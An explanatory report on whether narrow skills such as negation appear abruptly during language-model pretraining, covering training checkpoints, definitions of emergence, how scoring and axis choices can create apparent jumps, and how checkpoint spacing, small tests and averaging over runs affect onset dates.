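# Do narrow reasoning skills such as negation appear suddenly when a language model is trained?

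## Training checkpoints, narrow skills and the idea of sudden learning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers start with random weights (the numbers that determine what it computes), feed it billions or trillions of words, and adjust the weights after every batch to improve its predictions. Although each adjustment is tiny, researchers who test a model at intervals during training sometimes find an ability missing at one test and present at the next. They disagree about how often such jumps are real. The dispute is easiest to study with narrow skills, because a dedicated test can isolate them. These are single, simple operations such as copying a word, forming a plural or taking account of the word "not".

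Whether a skill appears gradually or suddenly matters for forecasting. Developers can predict a model's average error reasonably accurately from its size and computing budget, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position*, but apart from some recent success with benchmarks, they rarely predict what a model will be able to do. Early test scores hint at later ones if a skill grows steadily, but they give no warning if it stays at chance level and then jumps. A developer who wants to change the training data before an unwanted behaviour appears would then have no trend to act on.

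### How a model learns to predict the next token

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, as a candidate for what comes next. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

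p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Trott uses the sentence "I like my coffee with cream and ___" as an example in *How a model got its weights*. A good model gives "sugar" a high probability. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "sugar" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; if the probability was 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss.

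The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, z_a − z_b = ln(p_a / p_b). A tester can therefore measure on a continuous scale how strongly a model favours "Madrid" over "Paris", even before the model can write a sensible sentence.

The loss that developers watch during training is an average over many tokens, and Trott points out that this average combines things a model may learn at quite different times. A sudden gain in one narrow skill can therefore be too small to notice in the average. Suppose that handling "not" correctly lowers the loss by 2 on the tokens it affects, and that these are one token in ten thousand. If the model learned the whole skill at once, the average loss would fall by only 0.0002.

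Each layer of the network contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Trott describes an experiment on the word "lamb", which means one thing after "marinated" and another after "friendly". In a very small model, certain heads began to draw on the word before "lamb" at about the same point in training as the model began to separate the two meanings. Disabling those heads made the model worse at distinguishing the meanings. The effect was weaker in larger models because other heads did overlapping work. A head that helped process negation would similarly have to carry information about "not" forward to the position where the model produces its answer.

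### Checkpoints and seeds

To study when a language model learns a skill, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at different points in training. Most developers who publish a model publish only the last checkpoint.

The most widely used public set is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights), on the same text in the same order, so a difference between two sizes at the same training step cannot come from the data. The smallest model has 48 attention heads and the largest has 1,440. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run takes 143,000 steps, or roughly 300 billion tokens. The group released 154 checkpoints for each model: the random starting weights, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and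 then one every 1,000 steps.

The time at which a skill appears in one training run can still come from luck. A seed is the random starting point that makes one run differ from another with the same design. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine runs at each of five small sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes ten runs per size and about 7,000 new checkpoints. The seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the batches. Trott describes the runs as sharing their data order, but the paper contradicts this. Overall benchmark scores were similar from seed to seed, apart from two runs of the 410-million model whose loss spiked during training. Single skills may vary more. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports high variation between runs in the time at which a capability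 appears, so the timing in one run may be a poor guide to the timing in another.

The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, are larger and more recent. *OLMo* (2024) came with more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, and tools for looking up which text the model had received at each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) added models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters and thousands of checkpoints. Those models trained on between 4 and 6.6 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Pythia. *Olmo 3* (2025) is the newest generation, with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters.

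The same step number can correspond to different amounts of training data in these families. Step 1,000 comes after 2.1 billion tokens in a Pythia run but after about 8.4 billion in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, according to a list of checkpoints in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026). Van der Wal and colleagues found that their small models began to give non-random answers at around 2 billion tokens. If the larger Olmo model behaves similarly, it would begin to do so well before step 1,000.

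A change in the training text can also make a skill seem to appear suddenly. The OLMo 2 developers used 90–95% of their computing for pretraining and the rest for a stage called mid-training, with better web text and synthetic mathematics meant to repair weaknesses. *Olmo 3* reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 12.7 in mathematics at the end of pretraining and 41.7 after mid-training, which took only a few per cent of the tokens. That jump would look like sudden learning on a plot of the whole run, but because it followed a change of text, it is poor evidence about what happens when the text stays the same.

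### Larger models and later checkpoints

Much of the argument about sudden abilities compares models of different sizes, rather than one model at different stages of training. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", a definition that most later work uses or disputes. Each point on their plots is a separate model, and the horizontal axis shows the amount of computation used in training or the number of parameters. In the GPT-3 family, for example, scores on a test of short arithmetic problems stayed close to zero until the model with 13 billion parameters, where they rose sharply. In Google's LaMDA family, the same rise came only at 68 billion.

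So the definition concerns size, and none of the points on those plots shows a model partway through training. The two are easy to confuse because Wei and colleagues call the change a phase transition, and researchers who follow a single run use the same phrase for a sharp change between checkpoints. Later writers have also made suddenness part of the term's meaning. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes these abilities as arriving abruptly once scale reaches a certain level, whereas the 2022 definition, taken literally, requires only that an ability be absent below that level and present above it.

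A skill can appear suddenly as models get larger without appearing suddenly during training, and the reverse is also possible. If models of every size learned a skill gradually, but small ones learned so slowly that training ended before they made noticeable progress, a comparison of the finished models would show an emergent ability even though no training run contained a jump. If every model instead acquired the skill abruptly after 5 billion tokens, all the finished models would have it, so it would not be emergent in the 2022 sense despite the jump in each run.

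The two can still share a cause. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, tested checkpoints about 43 billion tokens apart, and plotted the scores against loss. The scores for all three sizes fell on a single curve. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved smoothly from the beginning. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and math word problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes a similar pattern for the ability to resume a sequence from earlier in the prompt. Larger models acquired this ability after fewer training examples, but at nearly the same loss.

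On this account, a bigger model has an ability that a smaller one lacks because it is further along in the same learning process. That is a plausible link between size and time, but it gives limited support to sudden learning. Du and colleagues found that improvement on the four hard benchmarks started late and was then a climb. Broad examinations also mix many skills, so a threshold there does not show that any one narrow skill has a threshold. Loss is also an uneven measure of training time, since it drops quickly early in training and slowly afterwards, so a bend that looks sharp when plotted against loss can stretch over a great many tokens.

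Some findings appear only when researchers compare models of different sizes at several points in training. Biderman and colleagues compared the Pythia models' accuracy on a task with how often the relevant terms occurred in the training text. A correlation between the two appeared after about 65,000 steps, nearly halfway through training, in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more, but was largely absent from the smaller ones. Someone with only the finished models would have seen the difference between sizes but not when it arose.

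### A claim in three parts

The idea of sudden learning usually comes as part of a larger picture, which makes three claims:

1. Narrow reasoning skills begin abruptly during training.
2. Each such skill is a separate module inside the network.
3. General reasoning arises when the model combines these modules.

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trace related ideas through earlier research, including that capabilities are discrete and that complex skills depend on simpler ones. They note that this research had left open whether the ideas hold together in large-scale pretraining. They don't logically have to, because abruptness concerns when a skill appears, modularity concerns where in the network the work happens, and combination concerns what the model can do with its skills afterwards.

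A skill could appear abruptly during training without being a module, a separate component of the network. Many small changes across the whole network might together pass a tipping point and improve dozens of tasks at once. A researcher could then identify when the skill appeared but would find no single component whose removal eliminates it. The standard example of an abrupt change is the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt, but this example doesn't show whether other skills have their own heads.

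A module could also grow slowly. One attention head might strengthen over a hundred billion tokens, so the skill would improve slowly even though removing that head would destroy it. Having the component also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found that models which often answer negated questions wrongly contain components that process negation correctly, while attention in the late layers promotes simple shortcuts. A working component for negation may therefore form at a very different point in training from when right answers appear.

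A model can learn to combine skills without a sudden jump in ability or a dedicated module. Liu and colleagues tested nine models on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones, which chain simple operations together, such as turning "run" into "running" and then capitalizing every letter. The models mostly became able to do the composite tasks after the simple tasks that make them up. But the study ordered the tasks by the first checkpoint at which a model passed an accuracy threshold, with checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart. This doesn't show how sharply accuracy rose, so slow, diffuse learning could produce the same order.

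A model could also learn distinct skills suddenly and still combine them poorly. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes models that do well on familiar kinds of problem but fail after small changes in wording, perhaps because they rely on several interacting mechanisms, some of them competing, where a person would follow one procedure. The best-known theory of discrete skills, which calls its indivisible units quanta, typically treats those units as independent. It could be right that skills are learned in sudden steps and still not explain reasoning.

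### Why negation is a useful test

Negation can apply to statements about any subject, such as birds, capital cities or prime numbers, so a tester can vary the subject while keeping the operation the same. If a model handles "not" correctly only in statements about birds, it has probably learned something about birds rather than a general skill of negation.

Copying is just as general, but negation can reverse the right answer while leaving almost all of the prompt unchanged. "A robin is a bird" is true and "A robin is not a bird" is false. Two prompts like these, which differ only in the feature being tested, form a minimal pair, and the tester can measure how much the extra word changes the logits. On true-or-false questions, the reversal also helps the tester distinguish missing knowledge from missing skill, which most tests don't separate. On the negated statements, a model that knows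 nothing about robins will be right about half the time, while a model that knows everything about robins but ignores "not" will always be wrong. Both models would score about half on plain and negated statements combined, so the tester has to score the two kinds of statement separately.

Open questions test negation less clearly. Almost any answer except Madrid is correct for "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model can pass by naming any other city, whether or not it understood the "not".

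Negation is also hard enough for language models that it is worth finding out when they learn it. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that early models trained to fill in blanks were more likely to complete "A robin is not a ___" wrongly, with "bird", than correctly. Newer models still make this kind of error. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested recent open and commercial models, which repeated the same answer, such as "Madrid", under negation in 37–71% of cases. These results are for finished models. A model that fails on half of its negated questions could have reached that level in one jump or gradually over a trillion tokens, and only tests on its checkpoints can show which happened.

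## What counts as an abrupt onset, and how a score can create one

Testing a model's checkpoints produces a curve of test score against amount of training. To judge from that curve whether a skill appeared abruptly, the tester needs a definition of "abruptly". The tester also has to choose how to score the answers and how to draw the training axis, and either choice can make the skill's onset look sudden or gradual in the same training run.

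### Measuring how abrupt a rise is

A workable definition starts from the level where the score begins, usually chance, and the level where it settles. Let t10 be the step at which the score has made a tenth of that gain, t90 the step at which it has made nine tenths, and T the length of the run. The width of the rise is then

W = (t90 − t10) / T

Electronics engineers measure a signal's rise time in much the same way. Suppose a true-or-false score rises from 50% to 90%, passing 54% at t10 and 86% at t90. If those points fall at steps 20,000 and 21,000 of a 143,000-step run, W is 0.7%. If they fall at steps 20,000 and 90,000, W is 49%. An onset is abrupt if W is small, but there is no mathematical cutoff for "small", so reporting W is more useful than just calling an onset abrupt.

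An abrupt rise is different from a discontinuity, in which a quantity jumps from one value to another without taking any value in between. Each training step normally changes the weights slightly, and because the logits depend continuously on the weights, they normally change slightly too. A skill that takes 1,000 steps to appear in a 143,000-step run has an abrupt onset, but that onset is still made up of 1,000 small changes.

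Researchers often call such a rise a phase transition, a term that has a more exact meaning in physics. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, summarise the textbook account, in which a control parameter such as temperature crosses a critical value and an order parameter, which describes the state of the whole system, changes in response. In a first-order transition the order parameter jumps, as the density of water does when it boils. In a second-order transition it grows continuously from zero while fluctuations become very large. So even in physics, a phase transition need not involve a jump. Hong and Hong also cite a caution from a review by Bahri and colleagues that neural networks operate far from thermal equilibrium, which makes the term a metaphor.

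Machine-learning researchers use the term loosely. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) applies it to any abrupt change in a behaviour or metric, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) applies it to qualitative shifts without assuming that they are discontinuous. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses it for a rise in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy on a grammar test, from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens. Readers therefore can't infer from the term alone how much training a rise took.

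### How smooth improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their argument is about models of different sizes, and it has five premises:

1. Within a family of models, the loss per token falls smoothly as the models get larger. As an illustration they use a power law, L = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is positive and α is negative.
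2. The probability of the correct token is p = exp(−L), so it rises smoothly as well.
3. Many tests give a point only if every token of the answer is right. If the answer has k tokens and errors are independent, the expected score is p^k.
4. When k is large, p^k stays close to zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply.
5. A small test can't register scores close to zero. With 100 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1%.

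A plot can therefore show an ability as missing in small models and present in large ones even when the models improve smoothly with size. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors are not really independent, but find that treating them as independent reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

The effect is large even for short answers. With ten tokens, all of which must be right, the numbers are:

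| Accuracy per token | Score for the whole answer | Expected wrong tokens out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The score for the whole answer rises by about 11 points as accuracy per token goes from 0.50 to 0.80, then by about 80 points as accuracy goes from 0.80 to 0.99. At 0.50, a model would most likely score zero on a test with 100 questions. The number of wrong tokens, in the last column, falls linearly as accuracy rises.

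Schaeffer and colleagues first tested this on arithmetic, using four models from the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only fully correct answers counted, accuracy showed the familiar jump with model size on answers of four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by counting how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct them. This score improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models were above chance on whole answers. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k predicts.

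They next examined BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests. In a list of emergent abilities that another researcher had compiled by hand, more than 92% of the cases used one of two scores. The first gives a point only for an exact match with the target text, and the second only if the model ranks the correct option first. For the LaMDA models, they replaced the second score with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models. One family of networks got steadily better at reconstructing pictures as its size grew, but appeared to acquire the ability suddenly when they counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff.

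The arithmetic and LaMDA results are the most convincing, because Schaeffer and colleagues changed only the scoring. The image experiments show that a score can create a jump, but they are weaker evidence about any particular jump in a language model. The automatic search for jumps in the BIG-Bench analysis probably misses some. It uses an "emergence score", which divides the total range of a model family's results by the typical difference between neighbouring sizes (the square root of the median squared difference). *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 and the typical difference is 10, so the emergence score is only 8.5, below the threshold Schaeffer and colleagues set, despite the jump from 20% to 90%. The hand-compiled list does not depend on this score.

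Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not ruling out emergent abilities in language models. Two later experiments found cases of emergence that remain under a different score. Du and colleagues rescored an English and a Chinese collection of exam questions by the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the loss threshold remained. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, report the same for the English exam and for a test of common sense. In these cases improvement starts late but is not necessarily sudden, whereas on some copying tasks the continuous probability itself jumps.

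The multi-token calculation applies to training time as well as model size, since p^k has the same shape whatever makes p rise. The first premise applies less well, because a smooth average loss can hide a leap on the few tokens that need a narrow skill. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* argues that such hidden changes are frequent. When a whole-answer score jumps between checkpoints, smooth learning could have produced the jump, but finding out whether it did requires measuring p on the relevant tokens.

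### Why a one-token test can still jump

Tests of negation often need only a one-token answer. The model reads "A robin is not a bird" and answers "true" or "false", or a tester compares the logits of two candidate words. Here k is 1 and p^k is p, so the length of the answer cannot explain a sudden rise in the score.

The score can also jump because the test records only which answer the model prefers, not by how much. Let d be the logit of "false" minus the logit of "true" for the robin sentence, so the model is right whenever d is above zero. Suppose d rises in a straight line from −2 to +2 over 100,000 steps, which is 0.04 for every 1,000 steps. Between a checkpoint at −0.02 and one at +0.02 1,000 steps later, the answer flips from wrong to right, even though d rose at the same rate as before. If "true" and "false" are the only options, the probability of the right answer went from 49.5%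 to 50.5%.

On a test with many sentences, whether the flips produce a jump in accuracy depends on how much d varies between sentences. Suppose d follows a bell curve across sentences, with a standard deviation of σ, and the whole curve moves up by the same 0.04 per 1,000 steps. Accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as the average d rises by about 2.56σ. If σ is 1, that takes 64,000 steps, or 45% of a 143,000-step run. If σ is 0.1, it takes 6,400 steps, or 4.5%. Tests with hundreds of negated sentences built from one template should therefore show sharper curves than tests with varied sentences, even if the model learns at the same steady pace.

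Switching to probabilities removes the sharp step but leaves some distortion. With two options, the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the logit difference. This probability goes from 10% to 90% as d goes from −2.2 to +2.2. If d climbs steadily from −20 to +20 during training, that rise takes up only about the middle ninth of the climb. Plotting the logit difference itself makes a steady change in the model's relative preference look steady, though it is not the one true scale of skill.

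### Steps or doublings

The horizontal axis causes similar trouble. On a linear axis every training step takes up the same space. On a logarithmic axis every doubling does, so the stretch from step 1,000 to step 2,000 is as wide as the stretch from 50,000 to 100,000. For a 143,000-step run, with a log axis that starts at step 1, the shares are:

| Rise | Share of all steps | Share of the log axis |
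|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| Step 50,000 to 100,000 | 35% | 5.8% |
| Pythia's grammar score, 128 million to 4 billion tokens | 1.4% | 29% |

The grammar result is abrupt if measured in training steps but gradual if measured in doublings of the step count, since it took about five doublings. A rise late in training can take a third of the run and still look abrupt on a log plot. A rise's share of the steps also depends on the length of the run, and its share of the log axis depends on where the axis starts. The first rise in the table would take up 0.07% of the steps if the developer had trained ten times as long, and 9.5% of the log axis if the axis started at step 100.

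*Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory*, a forum post by Järviniemi (2024), explains a statistical theory which predicts that the kind of solution the data favour can switch abruptly as data accumulate. In the comments, one reader doubted that real transitions are so brief. Another replied that, under the theory, most should take relatively few training steps. The first reader answered that all known cases, meaning anything with an S-shaped loss curve, seem to take up a fairly large share of log training time, tentatively more than 5%, except in extreme runs such as a tiny model trained on a vast amount of text.

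The sceptic gave no list of cases, so the figure is a rough impression. Even if it is right, it doesn't contradict the reply. On a log axis from step 1 to step 143,000, 5% of the length is a factor of about 1.8 in the step number. A skill that appeared between steps 1,000 and 1,800 would meet the sceptic's 5% threshold and still take less than 0.6% of the run. The objection does apply to late transitions, where the same factor can cover tens of thousands of steps.

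One supporter of the theory replied on other grounds. The supporter accepted that a whole network might have too many transitions for the idea to be useful, but pointed to new methods for examining its parts separately, and added that some changes in a model's internal complexity hardly show in the loss. A reader asked Liam Carroll, who wrote an earlier series of posts on the theory, a related question about grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. The reader wanted to know how "discontinuity" could describe a change that often takes up most of the training time. Carroll guessed that the long decline in error contains many smaller transitions. He also acknowledged that the theory deals with the amount of data and doesn't directly account for training steps. His guess may be right, but a smooth curve doesn't support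 it until someone finds the smaller transitions.

Hong and Hong tried to avoid the log axis. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and tracked, among other things, how many of its words were real. They report a distinct change early in training, visible on a linear axis but not in the loss. This is weak evidence for sudden learning, since it comes from one very small model. The multi-token explanation could also apply to the word count, because a word counts as real only if all its characters fit together.

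### When a skill counts as present

An onset can be dated in three ways. One is to find when the score reaches a fixed threshold, such as 80% correct. Another is to use a relative threshold, which is a set share of the skill's own final gain, such as half. The third is to find the elbow, the point at which the score leaves its starting level. These methods can give very different dates. Suppose skill A climbs in a straight line from 50% at step 10,000 to 95% at step 60,000, while skill B climbs from 50% at step 10,000 to 75% at step 20,000 and then stays there.

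| Definition of onset | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: score reaches 80% | step 43,000 | never |
| Relative: half the final gain | step 35,000 | step 15,000 |
| Elbow: score leaves 50% | step 10,000 | step 10,000 |

Skill B rises much more abruptly than skill A, with a width of 5.6% of a 143,000-step run compared with 28%, but it has no onset under the fixed threshold. This matters for negation because finished models still make many errors on it. A fixed threshold suits a developer who needs to know when a model became reliable enough for some use. A relative threshold is better for studying how learning proceeds, because it can date a skill that the model only partly acquires. However, the tester can apply a relative threshold only after the run has ended, and if the score never really moves, it will mark a fluctuation as the onset. The choice of threshold can also change the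 order in which skills seem to appear.

Snell and colleagues use the elbow. They fit the formula

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the starting level, A is the slope of the improvement and E is the loss at which improvement begins. They note that earlier work had fitted such scores well with an exponential curve, and say they chose a line with a corner because it marks a precise starting point. That is reasonable for forecasting. It also means the formula will put a corner into a curve that only bends, so a good estimate of E is no evidence that learning started suddenly.

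Their main experiment shows that the elbow also depends on how the model is tested. They took checkpoints of the OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and trained each one further on examples of the task before testing it, a procedure called finetuning. On exam questions and math word problems, the elbow moved to weaker checkpoints, and it moved further when they used more examples. So a checkpoint that scores at chance when prompted may need only a little more training to score above chance. This shows that checkpoints can differ even when they all score at chance. It does not prove that the skill was already there before finetuning, because some of the improvement may be new learning from the examples.

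### When a jump is evidence

A jump in a score is evidence of sudden learning only if the continuous measure behind the score also jumps. For a negation test, researchers should publish the logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers for each sentence, along with the share of correct answers. If accuracy jumps while the average difference rises gradually past zero, the jump comes from the scoring method. When answers have several tokens, researchers should score each token separately and compare answers of the same length.

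The score also has to isolate the effect of "not". A checkpoint that has become more likely to answer "false" to any statement will improve on false negated statements without having learned anything about negation. Testers can cancel out this general bias with minimal pairs, by subtracting the logit difference for "A robin is a bird" from the one for "A robin is not a bird". The size of the remainder matters as well as its direction. Sensitivity to negation, the share of pairs in which "not" moves the preference the right way, measures only direction, so it could jump from 50% to 100% because an effect that had averaged zero became barely positive in every pair.

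The tester should report the steps at which the rise begins and ends, the length of the training run, and the width of the rise in both steps and doublings of the step count. The curve should include enough of the flat stretches before and after to show where the rise starts and stops. The rise must also be larger than the ordinary fluctuation between checkpoints. Suppose the average effect of "not" on the logit difference stayed near 0.1 for 20,000 steps, reached 2.5 within the next 1,000 and then levelled off. No choice of threshold could have produced that rise, and it would be narrow by either measure of width.

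## How many checkpoints, test items and training runs it takes to date an onset

Even a good score can give an unreliable onset date if it comes from too few checkpoints, too few test questions or only one training run. Having plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

### Checkpoint spacing

When checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart, a rise that falls entirely between two of them looks the same as a sudden step, even if it lasts 19 billion tokens. In both cases, the plot shows the old score at one checkpoint and the new score at the next. If a rise lasts 5 billion tokens and starts at a random point, there is a 25% chance that a checkpoint will fall within it and show an intermediate score.

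Liu and colleagues, whose tests of simple skills include one on negation, report that their checkpoints were roughly 20 billion tokens apart and that they took about 20 from up to the first trillion tokens of each run. Twenty checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be about 50 billion apart, so the gaps in the longer runs may be wider than 20 billion. Wide gaps are less of a problem for finding the order in which skills appear, which was their aim, than for dating an onset.

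Biderman and colleagues saved the Pythia checkpoints much closer together, every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. At that rate, a gap of 20 billion tokens covers about 9,500 Pythia steps.

| Gap between checkpoints | Pythia steps | Share of a 300-billion-token run | Checkpoints inside a 5-billion-token rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 billion tokens | 1,000 | 0.7% | 2 or 3 |
| 20 billion tokens | 9,500 | 6.7% | 0 or 1 |
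| 50 billion tokens | 23,800 | 17% | 0 or 1 |

Pythia's checkpoints are still too far apart to show the shape of a very short rise. A developer has to save a checkpoint every 200 steps to get five inside a rise that lasts 1,000 steps.

Evenly spaced checkpoints work worst at the start of training, when a single gap can contain many doublings of the step count. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* cites estimates of when induction heads form that range from 64 million to 3 billion tokens. The first OLMo checkpoint after the start of training comes at about 4 billion tokens, probably too late to catch the change. The researchers therefore used Pythia, which has early checkpoints, and trained small models of their own. For these they saved 30 checkpoints within the first billion tokens, at intervals of 1 million tokens, then 10 million, then 100 million.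 Each checkpoint after the first came at no more than twice the token count of the one before.

Testing every saved checkpoint takes computing time, so researchers often skip some. Van der Wal and colleagues ran their benchmarks only at every 10,000th step after step 3,000, a gap of 21 billion tokens. Testing a few widely spaced checkpoints, and then every saved checkpoint around the rise, gives a precise date with less computing. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* uses a binary search, which needs only about eight tests to search 154 checkpoints. This finds the date of the onset without tracing the full learning curve, and it works only if the model keeps the skill once it has it.

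### What 12 questions can show

The negation test that Liu and colleagues used has 12 items. The question in one of them is whether "Some robots cannot move" is a correct logical negation of "All robots can move". Under one of their definitions, a skill's onset is the first checkpoint at which accuracy exceeds 80%, which on this test means at least ten correct answers.

A model that guesses, with an even chance of being right on each item, will sometimes get ten. There are 2^12 = 4,096 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. Of these, 66 have exactly ten right, 12 have eleven and one has all twelve, so

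P(at least 10 right) = (66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 79 / 4,096 ≈ 1.9%

That is a small risk for one test. But the tester repeats the test at about 20 checkpoints and records the first pass. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one pass would be

1 − (1 − 79/4,096)^20 ≈ 32%

Almost a third of guessing models would then get an onset date for a skill they don't have. A failure at the next checkpoint would not remove the date, because by definition it depends only on the first pass.

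A test this short also misses real skill. A model whose true accuracy is 80% gets at least ten of 12 right only 56% of the time, so it may pass the mark several checkpoints late. A score of ten out of 12 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to 95%, using a standard 95% interval. More items help with both problems:

| Items | Correct answers needed | Guesser passes one test | Guesser passes at least once in 20 independent tests | Standard error if true accuracy is 80% |
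|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 1.9% | 32% | 11.5 points |
| 25 | 21 | 0.05% | 0.9% | 8 points |
| 50 | 41 | 0.0003% | 0.006% | 5.7 points |

Liu and colleagues also date onsets with a 50% threshold. They describe their thresholds as above chance for all tasks, but 50% is chance on true-or-false items. A model that guesses at random gets seven or more of 12 such items right 39% of the time, and would almost certainly do so at least once in 20 independent tests. Liu and colleagues also count only exact matches with the expected answer, so a checkpoint that answers anything other than "True" or "False" scores zero. Passing the 50% threshold may therefore mean only that the model has learned the answer format.

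The 32% figure is probably too high, because checkpoints are not independent. The tester asks the same 12 questions every time, and neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training. A model that leans towards "true" on the robot item by chance may well lean the same way at the next checkpoint. If its 12 answers never changed, the 20 tests would amount to one, and the risk would fall back to 1.9%. Real models are probably somewhere between these extremes. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers that small Pythia models gave during training with their final answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 at chance level, 1 if all answers match), was about 0.5 between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and rose after that, so the models kept many of their answers but not all.

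The chance of passing also changes if the model favours one answer. A model that always replies "true" scores 50% on a test with six true and six false items, so it never reaches the 80% threshold. If the answer to ten of the 12 items is "true", it always passes. A model that replies "true" 90% of the time, whatever the question, passes a balanced test 0.07% of the time, but passes about 12% of the time if the answer to nine of the items is "true".

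An unbalanced test can produce a false jump. Suppose the correct answer is "true" for ten of twelve items, and the model switches from always answering "false" to always answering "true". Its score rises from 17% to 83% between two checkpoints, although its answers still don't depend on the question. Using equal numbers of true and false items prevents this. The tester should also publish how often each checkpoint gave each answer.

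Another safeguard is to require several passes in a row. Liu and colleagues tried a version of their definition that requires accuracy above 80% at three consecutive checkpoints. If the model's guesses are independent at each checkpoint, this cuts the risk of a false onset over 20 checkpoints from 32% to about 0.013%. It helps much less if guesses tend to carry over from one checkpoint to the next, and not at all if they never change. The rule also delays the date for a skill whose accuracy stays near the threshold. A model with a true accuracy of 80% passes three independent tests in a row only 17% of the time, compared with 94% for a model with a true accuracy of 95%. The rule helps against brief flukes, but a longer and more varied test is better.

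### What an average over training runs hides

Averaging the scores from several seeds into a single curve can make sudden learning look gradual. Suppose ten runs each jump from 50% to 90% in a single step, the first at step 10,000, the second at step 20,000 and so on up to step 100,000. The average then climbs by four percentage points every 10,000 steps. It makes a tenth of its gain by step 10,000 and nine tenths by step 90,000, so its width is 80,000 steps, or 56% of a 143,000-step run, even though the width in each run is close to zero.

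Psychologists have long known that averaging learning curves can hide sudden changes in individuals. *Slow or sudden* traces this warning to Krechevsky in the 1930s and Estes in the 1950s, and argues that averaging over animals contributed to the view that learning is slow and gradual. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Estes's point was that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same average. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* gives separate curves for 20 rodents, half of which first improved in the first session and half in the second. Most transitions took 10 to 20 trials, and some happened almost from one trial to the next.

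People who repeatedly try to memorise the same list show a similar pattern. Their average recall improves steadily. *Revisiting Hebb* fits a model that estimates when each person starts to learn and how fast, and allows for people who never learn the list. The estimated individual curves start late and then rise more steeply than the average. A gentle average slope is therefore no evidence that language models learn gradually, though these results don't show that they learn suddenly.

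Some training runs may also never acquire a skill. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition from 200 seeds at each size and tested them on longer numbers than they had practised. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs doing well and others failing. As the models got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the average rose more smoothly because the share of successful runs was growing. If q is the share of successful runs, s their average score and f the average score of the failures, then

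average score = q·s + (1 − q)·f

An average of 60% could mean that every run scores about 60%, or that six runs in ten score 100% and the rest score zero.

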